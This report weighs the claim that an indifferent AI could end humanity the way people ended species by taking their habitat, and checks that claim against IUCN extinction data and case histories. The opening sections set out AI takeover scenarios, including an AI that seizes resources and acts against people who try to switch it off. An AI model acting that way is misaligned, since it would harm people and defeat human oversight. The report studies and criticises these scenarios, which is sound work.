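# Extinction by habitat destruction as a model for the danger from indifferent AI

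## The argument and what it claims

People have driven many species to extinction while pursuing other goals. They cleared forest to plant crops, drained marshes and dammed rivers, and animals and plants that lived only in those places died out. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) infer that a powerful AI system could end humanity in much the same way, by diverting the land, energy and materials people live on to goals unrelated to humans, rather than by attacking people. The inference has no settled name, so this report calls it the "habitat-destruction model".

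A species can go extinct even if nobody wants it to, and this claim is not hard to defend. It is easily confused with the claim that humans would probably go extinct if a powerful AI cared nothing for them. The second claim needs much more evidence because it is about what is likely, not only what is possible.

### The second-species argument

The model is a special case of a looser comparison between what humans did to other animals and what AI might do to humans. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called this comparison the "second species" argument in his 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can). Ngo argues that intelligence gives people more control over the world than any other species has, because it lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. He says AI will eventually outdo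 people at the tasks by which they keep that control. If the systems do not want to obey, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Ngo divides the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. He argues only that there is a significant chance of all this happening if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

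Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the same story about gorillas. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that their ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints the passage. In *AI*, a set of lecture slides, he asks whether gorillas are "glad they created humans". His "gorilla problem" is whether people can stay in charge of their own affairs once much more intelligent machines exist.

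The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in a 2024 essay: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and "That's scary." He uses it when he has two sentences to explain AI risk, and he calls it "very far from airtight logic". His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives the main reason the logic isn't airtight. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people can control much about how they build AI systems and how much power they hand over.

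Another objection, from AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by Katja Grace and colleagues, is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. Human dominance may also owe less to individual brains than to culture, through which people store and pass on what they learn. This does not seem to remove the worry, since AI systems can also work in groups and create technology, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* observes. Carlsmith's point about steering is harder to answer, and the history of extinction offers no evidence for or against it.

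### Hostility, rivalry and indifference

Carlsmith also notices that the comparison draws on a story of conflict between species, in which the newcomers are competitors. Habitat destruction is different from competition, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

Hostility is wanting a species harmed or gone, as when someone who loathes wasps walks to the far end of a wood to burn a nest. Rivalry is treating another party as an opponent to beat or remove because of what it might do. A baker may bear mice no ill will but trap them because they would spoil the flour. Indifference is giving another party's survival no weight, for or against, in one's goals. A driver on a summer night chooses a route without trying to hit moths or avoid them.

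Incidental extinction is the loss of a species as a side effect of activity aimed at something else, as when a builder fills in a pond for a car park and wipes out the last population of a snail species. The term describes the outcome, so it applies even if the builder is fond of snails and did not know they were there. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that AI risk arises "from indifference, not malevolence", and extends "indifference" to cover a well-meaning AI that is ignorant of what humans value. It seems better to keep ignorance separate, because information can correct it.

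The best-known statements fit these terms less neatly than one might expect. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a plain rivalry version in a 2017 post, "The Merge", which Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* quotes. He wrote that two species will have conflict if they "both want the same thing and only one can have it", and here both want to be the dominant species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts excerpts, asks why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch, and answers that humans are "an intelligent adversary" who foresee threats and plan around them. A superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any person, would do so better.

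Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes at length an older passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", Moravec writes, and he gives the example of South America's marsupials, which northern placental mammals displaced within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama rose. In his robot scenario, the robot industries compete with one another and don't treat humans as opponents. They bid for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who cannot afford the necessities of life disappear. Ecologists would call this exploitation competition, which is harming another organism by using up a shared resource, without contact or aggression. Moravec allows that governments could delay this outcome, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and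 using the revenue to support people.

The indifference version also has a famous sentence, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In the book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He imagines an AI with molecular nanotechnology that could rearrange the solar system unopposed and would have no use for robot armies or blackmail. He has therefore already assumed that humans cannot stop it.

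Stephen Hawking compared the danger from AI to the flooding of an anthill. In answers to Reddit users, reproduced in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), he wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he argued, but if the valley to be flooded has an anthill in it, "too bad for the ants". He used the passage again in his last book, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the point more bluntly. In the podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Clearer Thinking, 2025), he describes very smart systems rearranging the world for purposes nobody chose, "and we die as a side effect".

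Only Hawking's example is habitat destruction in the strict sense, because the ants lose the ground they live on to a dam whose builders have no use for ants. In Yudkowsky's, humans are themselves the raw material, so they are more like an animal that people hunted for its meat or feathers. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* offers farmed pigs as an example of indifference, but this example counts against extinction, since people keep enormous numbers of pigs even though they treat them badly.

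Altman gave his own version of the indifference argument in his 2015 post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, two years before "The Merge". In the scenario he considers more probable, a superhuman machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes humans out in pursuit of some other goal, because most goals could use resources that people now use. He compares this to people washing their hands so that bacteria do not "get in the way of our plans". Like the example of the baker and the mice, this comparison shifts from indifference to rivalry. The shift is natural, and something in the subject itself may explain it.

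### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the habitat-destruction model runs as follows.

1. People neither hated nor fought most of the species they ended.
2. Those species died out because people used, on a large scale, what the species needed to live.
3. A capable AI that gave humans no weight would use resources on such a scale.
4. Humans need those resources and could not prevent the loss.

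So AI could drive humans extinct without hostility or rivalry.

The premise about hatred and fighting concerns motive, and case histories are the best evidence for it. A database entry that lists hunting as the cause doesn't show whether the hunters hated the animal, feared for their sheep or wanted food. Databases are more useful for the premise about resources because they record causes across many species. Ecological theory can then explain how the loss of land kills off a population that nobody attacks directly.

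An extinction can fit one of those two premises without fitting the other. People may have ended a species without ill will and without taking its habitat. They may have killed or collected its members faster than it could replace them, which conservationists call overexploitation. Or their ships may have brought rats, cats or another invasive species, meaning an organism that people carry to a new place, on purpose or not, and that harms the natives there. If rats ate an island bird to extinction, the extinction was incidental, but it is a poor example of extinction by resource use. The smaller the share of extinctions in the record that land use caused, the less the record can support this model, and the size of that share is an empirical question.

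The history of extinction offers no direct evidence for the claim about AI's use of resources. In the same Reddit session, a biologist objected to Hawking that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce, and that nobody has shown that an AI would take any interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed, in the exchange that Tegmark reproduces, that a designed system could in principle have any goal. He relied instead on a thesis of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, known as instrumental convergence, that a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and more resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. Judging whether the thesis holds, and on what scale, requires theory about AI goals, physical and economic estimates, and to some extent evidence from the behaviour of present systems.

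The words "no weight" are important in that premise because even a small weight could change the outcome. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (Caplan 2016), Yudkowsky restated his position in economic terms, saying that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost because the AI could use your atoms for something else. An AI that gives human survival exactly zero weight would not give up any resources or time, however little, to leave humans what they need to live. If the weight is slightly above zero, the outcome depends on how much the AI would have to give up, and writers on AI risk disagree sharply about that.

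Humans plainly need food, water, breathable air and a tolerable temperature, as the last premise says. Its other claim, that they could not prevent the loss of these things, is far less clear. The comparison with ants and snails is weakest here, because ants do not know about the dam, while people would notice, object and try to switch the machine off. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act against people even if it cared nothing about them, and it would then no longer be ignoring them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* describes this change, in which humans become obstacles to the system's goal and end up in an adversarial relationship with it. The pure indifference account therefore seems to require that humans are already too weak to be worth opposing, or that they do not see the loss coming until it is too late. The main evidence on this point comes from scenario studies,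 which trace how such a sequence might unfold and are much weaker evidence than a count of extinct birds.

### Losing control and dying out

Gorillas lost control of their future to humans long ago but survive in the forest people have left them, so Russell's example shows loss of control without extinction. Ngo's argument also ends in loss of control. In it, humanity loses "the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future", which could happen even if everyone survived.

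An AI takeover usually means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against the will of the people in it. A takeover does not entail extinction, which would also require the systems in control to kill people or use up what people need everywhere that people live. The habitat-destruction model is a proposal about this further step. Evidence that AI systems might escape human control therefore leaves the question of extinction open. Extinction could also happen without a takeover. In the passage from Moravec that Joy quotes, robot firms outbid people in a market that people set up, and humans die out through lawful purchases rather than seizure.

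### One case or the whole record

One confirmed case of people driving a species extinct by using its habitat, without wishing to harm it or seeing it as a threat, would prove that one species can end another without hostility or rivalry. One case is enough, even if people exterminated many other species on purpose. Read this way, the comparison is a reply to the view that AI could be dangerous only if it were malicious. It does not by itself establish that an AI could do the same to humans, because the premises about AI's use of resources and about human helplessness must also be at least possibly true.

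Many writers draw stronger conclusions than that from the record. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger argues that human cognitive abilities let people outcompete other species for resources, "leading to many extinctions", and that AI could likewise deprive people of what they need. Krueger says only that this could happen, whereas Moravec's "almost never survive" is a claim about frequency. Soares makes a forecast when he tells Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI built by anything like present methods would be "a death sentence", but he bases it mainly on how developers train AI and hardly at all on the fate of other species.

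A forecast for humans based on past extinctions needs a base rate, which here is the proportion of species that died out because a more capable species used their habitat. This is easily confused with the proportion of extinctions caused by habitat loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have used the habitat of 10,000 species, and 100 species have died out, 80 of them because of that habitat loss. Habitat loss then caused 80 per cent of extinctions, but only 0.8 per cent of the species whose habitat people used died out for that reason. The forecast depends on the second figure, and calculating it requires counting the species that survived as well as those that died out.

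Even the right proportion would apply to humans only if there is some reason to group them with the species counted. Humans number in the billions, live on every continent and eat almost anything, unlike a snail found in one pond, which suggests that the proportion overstates the danger. But people have never used more than part of the Earth's surface, and some have gone to great trouble to save species that were in the way. A very capable AI that gave humans no weight might have neither limit, so the species that survived may have done so for reasons that would not protect humans.

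## What extinction databases say about causes

The extinctions recorded over the past five centuries support the model's first premise better than its second. As far as we can tell from the records, people hated or fought few of the species that died out. But invasive species, mostly on islands, played a part in more of these extinctions than habitat destruction did. Habitat destruction does rank first among the threats to species that are still alive.

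Most of the figures behind these statements come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which classifies species by extinction risk. How assessors fill in the list affects what the figures can mean.

### How assessors record an extinction and its causes

A species counts as "threatened" if assessors classify it as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. They may list it as Extinct only when "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) quotes the guidelines, which require exhaustive surveys of all known or likely habitat across the species' historic range, at the right times of day and year and over a period that suits its life cycle. Assessors are cautious because funding and legal protection usually stop once a species is officially extinct, so a premature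 announcement could lead to the loss of the last survivors.

Species that are very probably extinct stay in the Critically Endangered category with the tag "Possibly Extinct". In 2020 the IUCN had 986 entries with this tag or the equivalent tag for species that survive only in captivity. One was the Eskimo curlew, a wading bird that nobody has reliably seen since 1963. The IUCN's list of extinct species also leaves out those that disappeared before 1500.

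Assessors record causes using a standard scheme of numbered threat codes, which researchers then group into broader categories. *The greatest threats to species* (Hogue and Breon, 2022) uses five: habitat destruction, overexploitation, pollution, climate change, and invasive species together with diseases and genes. It counts a threat as habitat destruction only if people's direct use of the habitat eliminates or alters it, and as overexploitation only if people harvest the species itself. Felling a forest is therefore habitat destruction for the birds in it, but it can be overexploitation for the trees. None of the five categories is specifically for killing animals out of hatred or fear.

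Many extinct species have more than one listed cause. In *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012) called a cause primary if they estimated that it had produced most of a species' decline, and secondary if it had produced between 10 and 49 per cent. They counted both kinds, so their percentages add up to more than 100. For older extinctions, they sometimes had to infer the cause from what was harming other species in the same place, or from the order in which new threats arrived. The causes of even a recent extinction can be hard to separate. *Islands*, a journal editorial, lists cats, snakes, habitat disturbance by ants, and black rats carrying new diseases as likely contributors to the extinction of the Christmas Island shrew.

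### The causes of past extinctions

Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona made the broadest count, analysing 912 plant and animal extinctions since 1500. According to *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte 2025), most of the species lived only on islands, where invasive species were the most frequent cause of extinction. Many were apparently wiped out by predators and competitors that people had brought, such as rats, pigs and goats. On continents the most important cause was habitat loss.

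The continental record fits the habitat-destruction model well but contains few extinctions. The conservation news site Mongabay reports that nearly two-thirds of the 912 extinctions happened on islands, and that three-quarters of the continental ones happened in rivers and lakes. That leaves about 80 species, fewer than one in ten, that died out on dry land on a continent, and theirs is the situation most like that of humans. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (2026) puts the islands' share slightly higher, at about 70 per cent of documented extinctions since 1500, although islands make up only 6.7 per cent of the Earth's land.

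In *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, Leclerc, Courchamp and Bellard (2018) linked each of 249 extinct island species from the Red List to whichever of 11 types of threat had contributed to its decline. Of the 382 resulting links, 50.2 per cent were to invasive species, 24.1 per cent to exploitation of wildlife and 12.6 per cent to cultivation.

These are shares of links, not of species. Since the average species had about one and a half links, the figures imply that invasive species contributed to roughly 77 per cent of the extinctions, exploitation to 37 per cent and cultivation to 19 per cent. Leclerc and colleagues counted urbanisation and other habitat changes separately from cultivation, so the cultivation figure does not cover all habitat loss. But even if all the remaining links were to habitat loss, they and cultivation together would make up only about a quarter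 of all links, half the share of invasive species.

The pattern varies by type of organism. Among extinct island invertebrates, most of them snails, invasive species made up 79.3 per cent of the links. Among extinct plants, invasive species made up 32 per cent and cultivation 24 per cent. Cultivation was the only threat recorded for the very few extinct amphibians in the data.

Invasive species also have a large part in other analyses of the record, though not always the largest. Bellard and colleagues examined plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals in a 2016 study, reported in *Invasive species* (2026), a library entry from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. Invasive species ranked second among the threats associated with extinctions across the five groups combined, but first in three of the groups and first for vertebrates as a whole. *Open border ecosystems* cites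 an estimate by Doherty and colleagues that invasive predators alone contributed to the loss of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58 per cent of modern extinctions in those groups.

Bird extinctions are the best documented. Szabo and colleagues identified 141 bird species that had died out, or very probably had, since 1500. Invasive species contributed to 58.2 per cent of these extinctions, hunting to 52.4 per cent and agriculture to 14.9 per cent. The main cause was invasive species on oceanic islands, hunting on islands that lie on a continental shelf, and habitat loss from agriculture on continents. Among extinct subspecies, the regional forms of a species, invasive species were still the leading cause, but agriculture (31.9 per cent) overtook hunting (18.8 per cent), possibly because more of the lost subspecies had lived on continents.

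### Threats to living species

The order of causes is different for living species. Hogue and Breon used 2019 Red List data on 20,784 threatened species to count how many faced each type of threat. Assessors often list minor threats along with serious ones, so Hogue and Breon also read the assessors' written reasons for a random sample of 2,155 species to find the dominant threat to each. Habitat destruction affected 88.3 per cent of the full set and was the dominant threat for 71.3 per cent of the sample. The table compares these results with those for extinct species.

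| Species, and what the percentages count | Invasive species | Hunting, collecting or harvesting | Farming or habitat destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct island species: share of links | 50.2% | 24.1% | 12.6% (cultivation only) |
| Extinct birds: share of species | 58.2% | 52.4% | 14.9% (agriculture only) |
| Threatened island species: share of links | 16.0% | 22.4% | 22.3% (cultivation only) |
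| Threatened species worldwide: share affected | 25.0% | 26.6% | 88.3% |
| Threatened species worldwide: share by dominant threat | 6.8% | 7.4% | 71.3% |

Part of the contrast comes from geography, since the worldwide rows include continents and the island rows do not. But Leclerc and colleagues also found the change within islands. Invasive species' share as a cause is two-thirds lower among threatened island species than among extinct ones, and cultivation's share is nearly twice as high. Saban and Wiens found the same change across all the groups they studied. According to Stolte, most extinct species were molluscs and vertebrates that invasive species wiped out on islands, whereas most species now under threat live on the mainland and face habitat destruction.

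The difference has at least three possible explanations. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the species most vulnerable to invaders may have gone extinct first, leaving those that can live with rats and cats. They also suggest that the difference may partly reflect poor records, because assessors know little about extinctions from more than a century ago and sometimes record only the most likely cause. In their data, extinct species have 1.5 threats on average, compared with 2.6 for threatened species. The threats have also changed. Mongabay reports that in Saban and Wiens's data, extinctions from habitat loss have increased over time, while those from invasive species and overharvesting have declined.

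The Red List entries that Hogue and Breon used include threats that have not yet caused extinctions, and some that assessors expect in the future. Projections estimate how many extinctions such threats could cause. Stewart, Venditti and colleagues (2025), in *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, built a statistical model that predicts a bird species' Red List category from the scope and severity of its threats, its location, and its place in the evolutionary tree. They then assigned each category a probability of extinction within 100 years and simulated the outcome a thousand times. If present threats continue, their model projects that about 517 of 9,873 bird species will go extinct in the next century, more than three times the number of bird extinctions recorded since 1500.

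Stewart and colleagues next simulated removing one type of threat at a time. Ending habitat loss and degradation prevented about 141 of the 517 projected extinctions, more than removing any other threat. This supports the view that habitat destruction will matter more in future extinctions than it has in past ones. But the totals depend heavily on the simulation's assumed probabilities, especially the 99.9 per cent chance that a Critically Endangered bird species will die out within the century. And 141 is only 27 per cent of the projected losses. Almost all the birds in the analysis face several threats, so the threats that remain after one is removed are often enough to drive a species extinct.

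### Hostility, invasions and harvests

Red List data can give only a rough upper limit on how many extinctions happened because people wanted the species gone. People who want to get rid of an animal usually shoot, trap or poison it, and those deaths would mostly be classed as hunting or exploitation. On islands, exploitation contributed to about 37 per cent of extinctions, so hostility and rivalry together probably account for no more than that, and for much less if most of the hunters wanted food or feathers. For birds worldwide, the limit is higher, at 52.4 per cent. The conclusion that hostility was rare therefore rests partly on what is generally known about hunting, and only case histories can test it.

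Extinctions caused by invasive species fit the premise about motive but not the one about resources, since people who let rats ashore neither meant to kill birds nor took what the birds needed. In the bird data of Szabo and colleagues, which combine species and subspecies, invaders did their damage mainly by predation (117 cases). Degraded habitat was a factor in 31 cases, disease in 29, and competition for what the birds lived on in only 6.

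This also weakens the link between intelligence and extinction. According to the second-species argument, humans displaced other animals by being cleverer. Human ability explains how rats reached remote islands, but the rats needed no technology to kill the birds. The closest AI counterpart would be something harmful, such as a toxin or an engineered organism, that an AI released or let spread while working on another task. That could end humanity without hostility, but not through habitat destruction, so estimates of how much land or energy an AI might want would not help much in judging how likely it is.

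Overexploitation has the opposite profile. It is plainly a use of resources, but the species is itself the resource. The killing is deliberate even when nobody wants the species to disappear, and hunters who live off an animal have good reason to want it to last. The closest match in the AI literature is Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms. If the model covered overexploitation as well as loss of land, it would fit about a third of the island links (24.1 per cent plus 12.6), and slightly more with the minor habitat categories included. Invasive species still account for a larger share.

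The data don't affect the comparison if it relies on only one case, but they are evidence against the claim that people have usually driven species extinct by taking their habitat.

### Species missing from the record

The evidence so far comes from the small share of species that assessors have examined. According to Cowie and colleagues, by 2020 the IUCN had evaluated all known birds and 91 per cent of mammals but only 1.6 per cent of described invertebrates, which make up at least 95 per cent of animal species. It listed 882 species as extinct, or 0.04 per cent of the roughly two million described species.

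Cowie and colleagues put the true share of species that have died out at between 7.5 and 13 per cent, or 150,000 to 260,000 species. The estimate starts from a random sample of 200 land snail species. Expert assessments of the sample suggested that between 10 and 17 per cent of all land snail species had died out. The researchers chose snails because empty shells remain in the ground long after the animals have gone, so they can reveal extinctions that would leave no trace in most insects. Cowie and colleagues assumed that land snails are representative of all non-marine species, that three-quarters of species are non-marine, and that marine extinctions are negligible. Three-quarters of 10 to 17 per cent gives the range.

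They rightly call the first of these assumptions bold, because many land snails live on a single island or outcrop of rock and so may have suffered more than beetles or flies with wider ranges. Saban and Wiens found that extinctions were relatively rare among plants and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders). But the IUCN had evaluated only 0.9 per cent of known insect species by 2020, and Cowie and colleagues warn against taking the low number of listed insect extinctions as a sign that insects are safe. The true total is very probably far above 882, but it is hard to estimate how far above from 200 snail species.

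It is also unclear whether the missing extinctions would strengthen the habitat-destruction model. Many rare invertebrates come from remote tropical regions, where clearing one patch of forest could destroy a species' entire range, which suggests that habitat loss is under-represented in the record. But invasive species are the main cause of known invertebrate extinctions on islands. CREAF (2026), a Catalan ecological research centre, lists forest clearance for crops and towns, invasive species and domestic animals among the main causes of island extinctions, and an unrecorded snail species could have faced all of them.

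Delay distorts the record in a more predictable direction. Saban and Wiens dated extinctions mainly by the last sighting of the species (Butler 2025, *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us*). They found that extinctions peaked about a century ago and have since slowed in several groups, and Wiens gives conservation work as one reason. But a species that vanished twenty years ago may not yet have had the surveys that the Red List requires before listing it as extinct, so the most recent decades will look better than they were. Some living species are also past the point where removing the threat would save them. Stewart and colleagues projected that about 254 bird species would die out even if every present and future threat ended immediately, perhaps because earlier damage had left their populations too small to recover. Since habitat loss is now the main threat, these delays probably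 make the record understate its effect.

The 1500 cut-off also excludes a large group of earlier losses. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) lists 351 mammal species that have died out in the past 126,000 years. Historical reports document only 80 of them as losses since 1500. The other 271 are known from fossils and archaeological remains. The first jumps in the extinction rate overlap with the arrival of people in Australia and the Americas.

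To test whether people or climate explained the losses, Andermann and colleagues simulated the decline in the number of mammal species under different assumptions and compared each simulation with the actual decline. A simulation driven by human population density was 96 per cent accurate. One driven by global temperature was 63.6 per cent accurate, hardly better than the 59.4 per cent for a simulation with a constant extinction rate. Other researchers still argue that climate was the cause, alone or together with people, and some point out that archaeologists have found little direct evidence of hunting for many of the extinct animals.

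The study is strong evidence that people caused the extinctions, but weak evidence of how. The area of land that people occupied predicted the losses as well as their population did (97.1 per cent), and neither measure can distinguish killing animals from taking their habitat. The sizes of the lost species are more informative. Large mammals suffered most, which Andermann and colleagues attribute to hunting. Extinction rates for orders of mostly smaller mammals, such as rodents and primates, rose much later, probably because of widespread changes in land use. If these explanations are right, counting the prehistoric losses would raise overexploitation's share of mammal extinctions and lower that of invasive species, but it would not raise habitat destruction's share much.

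Birds lost before 1500 are harder to classify. Szabo and colleagues cite an estimate that Pacific islands lost around 2,000 species, mostly flightless or weak-flying birds called rails, though Cowie and colleagues note that this may be too high. In Hawaii, about half of the bird species disappeared in the centuries before Europeans arrived, through habitat destruction and predation.

### Why the Red List does not give a base rate

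The Red List gives a rough idea of how many species died out but not of how many lost habitat and survived, and a base rate requires both. Overall extinction rates also vary widely with the group and the period. Recorded extinctions since 1500 amount to 0.04 per cent of all described species, but to 1.5 per cent of the birds and mammals for which assessors had enough data. The estimate based on snails goes up to 13 per cent. Over 126,000 years, about 6 per cent of mammal species died out. Including every cause of extinction makes all of these figures too high as base rates for habitat loss, though including species that people hardly touched has the opposite effect.

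Habitat destruction affected about 18,000 of the species in Hogue and Breon's data, all of them still alive. That is around twenty for every extinction, from any cause, that Saban and Wiens counted. The ratio is not a survival rate, because many of the 18,000 may yet die out. Saban and Wiens also compared the groups that had lost the most species with the groups now at greatest risk, and found that past extinctions were "weak and unreliable predictors" of present danger. If the record predicts so little about living snails and birds, it is unlikely to provide a probability of human extinction.

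## Case histories sorted by motive

For some extinct species, though not for most entries in a database, it is fairly clear what people wanted and how much they knew about the damage.

*Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues, 2023) treats habitat loss, climate change and invasions as by-products of farming, trade and transport, and overexploitation as a direct result of what people value. That distinction helps, but people kill animals directly out of both appetite and fear, and they treat the animal as a rival only when they fear it. The table therefore lists motive and means separately for each case.

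| Species | What people were after | Did they want it gone? | Was habitat loss enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plectostoma sciaphilum*, a Malaysian snail | Limestone for cement | No | Yes |
| Xerces blue, a Californian butterfly | Building land | No | Probably |
| Chinese paddlefish | A dam, and fish to eat | No | Unclear |
| Steller's sea cow | Meat and fat | No | No |
| Passenger pigeon | Meat, and cleared forest | Mostly not | Probably not |
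| Stephens Island wren | A lighthouse | No | No |
| Thylacine, a Tasmanian predator | Safe sheep | Many farmers did | No |
| Falkland Islands wolf | Fur, and safe sheep | Sheep farmers did | No |
| Smallpox virus | An end to the disease | Yes | Yes, in a sense |

### Land and water taken for another purpose

The clearest case of habitat destruction is *Plectostoma sciaphilum*, a snail less than three millimetres tall that lived on one limestone hill, Bukit Panching, in the Malaysian state of Pahang. A cement company quarried the hill in the 2000s. Liew, Vermeulen and colleagues (2014), in *Plectostoma sciaphilum (van Benthem Jutting, 1952)*, report that the whole hill is gone and that water now covers the remains. Nobody hunted the snail, and no invasive species is needed to explain its loss. The case is enough to show that one species can end another by using its habitat, without hostility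 or rivalry.

Naturalists have since tried to draw cement companies' attention to other snails. In 2014 they named a new species *Charopa lafargei* after Lafarge, which was quarrying the only hill where anyone had found it. Lafarge began searching nearby hills for more of the snails. In January 2015 IUCN specialists wrote to another company, YTL Cement, about the "impending global extinctions" of species on two hills. Conservationists told Mongabay (2016) that three snail species there had probably died out. YTL replied that it was quarrying only one of the hills and was investigating the other claims.

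Sparing such snails would not cost much. Jaap Vermeulen, one of the naturalists, told Mongabay that a survey is cheap compared with opening a quarry, and that companies could prevent extinctions by quarrying large or clustered hills and leaving small isolated ones alone. But the cement companies' attitude was close to pure indifference, with some ignorance mixed in. Most had no policy on species confined to limestone, according to Vermeulen's colleague Tony Whitten, and some probably did not know that such species existed.

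The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the coastal dunes of San Francisco, where its caterpillars fed mainly on deerweed, and it declined as the city spread over the dunes. In 1875 the entomologist Hans Herman Behr told a friend that it was already extinct because building lots had replaced its habitat. Holloran and Williams, in *Butterflies*, quote his complaint that "between German chickens and Irish hogs no insect can exist besides louse and flea". But naturalists later found the butterfly on a patch of dunes above Lobos Creek, and an entomologist reportedly caught the last known specimens in March 1941.

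Two other factors may have contributed to the extinction. Argentine ants reached the region at about the time the butterfly declined, and Grewe, Kronforst and colleagues (2021), in *Museum genomics reveals the Xerces blue butterfly*, mention a proposal that they displaced the native ants that guarded its caterpillars. However, Argentine ants are known to tend the caterpillars of related butterflies, so they may have done no harm. The butterfly was also in decline long before the ants arrived. de-Dios, Fontsere and colleagues (2024), in *Whole genomes from the extinct Xerces Blue butterfly*, sequenced four museum specimens and used the variation within a genome to estimate past population sizes. They found a decline lasting tens of thousands of years, probably linked to climate, and called the destruction of the dunes "likely the final blow". That seems fair, but a butterfly that had lasted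 so long in small numbers might well have survived if nobody had built there.

Most of San Francisco's butterfly species survived the same urban development. Of the original 43 species, no more than 30 remained in 1910, and slightly more than 30 live there today. Some of the others survive elsewhere, such as the Pheres blue at Point Reyes, but the Xerces blue lived only on the city's dunes.

The Chinese paddlefish of the Yangtze is a real counterpart to Hawking's anthill. It grew up to seven metres long and swam upstream to spawn. In 1981 the Gezhouba Dam, a hydroelectric project, blocked the river. Adults could no longer reach the spawning grounds above it, and young fish could not get down to their feeding areas. *Extinction of one of the world's largest freshwater fishes* (Zhang, Jarić and colleagues, 2020) estimates from 210 sightings between 1981 and 2003 that the species had probably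 stopped reproducing by 1993 and had died out by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The team also surveyed the whole river basin in 2017 and 2018 and found 332 kinds of fish but no paddlefish.

The dam was only one cause of the paddlefish's extinction. People caught about 25 tonnes of paddlefish a year in the 1970s, and the population was falling steeply by the end of that decade, before the dam closed the river. The researchers told Mongabay (2020) that the fish above the dam died out mainly because they could not reproduce, while those below it suffered from degraded habitat and from nets set for other species. Wei Qiwei, a co-author of the study, named the dam as one of the main causes, according to Dialogue Earth. Nobody can now say whether the species would have died out from the dam without the fishing.

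Some of the people involved did consider the fish. China did not yet require environmental vetting of large projects when work on the dam began, but the plan prompted much research and debate. *Release program boosts Chinese sturgeon population* (Li and Liu, 2023) describes what followed. Biologists found that the commercially valuable carp adapted easily but the Chinese sturgeon, another migratory fish, did not. Officials considered building an expensive fish passage through the dam, but dropped the idea in 1982, after young sturgeon turned up below the dam, and chose cheaper measures such as releasing fish. The government protected the paddlefish by law in 1989, when it was nearly too late. Ivan Jarić, who also worked on the study, told Mongabay that conservation measures would probably have had to start in the 1970s or 1980s. Unlike Hawking's imaginary engineer, the authorities gave migratory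 fish some weight, but the paddlefish still died out.

The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze, is probably extinct. *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems* attributes its decline to accidental capture in fishing gear, collisions with vessels and wider damage to its habitat. Its loss was incidental because fishermen and ships' crews meant it no harm, although their nets and hulls killed dolphins directly.

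Habitat loss alone seems to have caused other extinctions. Gizmodo's *All the Species Declared Extinct This Decade*, which summarises 160 extinctions that the IUCN announced in the 2010s, includes a fish from China's Yilong Lake. Farmers drew water from the lake until it dried up for 20 days in 1981. A crayfish in Mexico lost its only pond when farmers pumped out the groundwater, and mining probably destroyed a Congolese plant that grew on copper-rich soil.

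Such cases are rarer than the anthill comparison suggests. Many of the other species on the list also faced rats, cats, disease or hunting, sometimes in addition to forest clearance. The species that faced only habitat destruction lived in places so small that a single quarry or irrigation scheme could destroy all of their habitat. Even for these species, the search for survivors may have been incomplete. The IUCN declared a second Mexican crayfish extinct in 2010 after its desert spring dried up, but scientists found plenty of them in another spring five years later.

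### Species that people used up

In 1741 the shipwrecked crew of the *St. Peter* found Steller's sea cow, a giant plant-eating marine mammal, living around what is now Bering Island. Georg Steller, the ship's naturalist, described its anatomy and how to kill and eat it. Fur traders then stopped at the island on their way to Russian America and ate the only remaining population (Pyenson, 2024, *How teeth, tusks and horny pads evolved together in sea cows*). The species was extinct by 1768.

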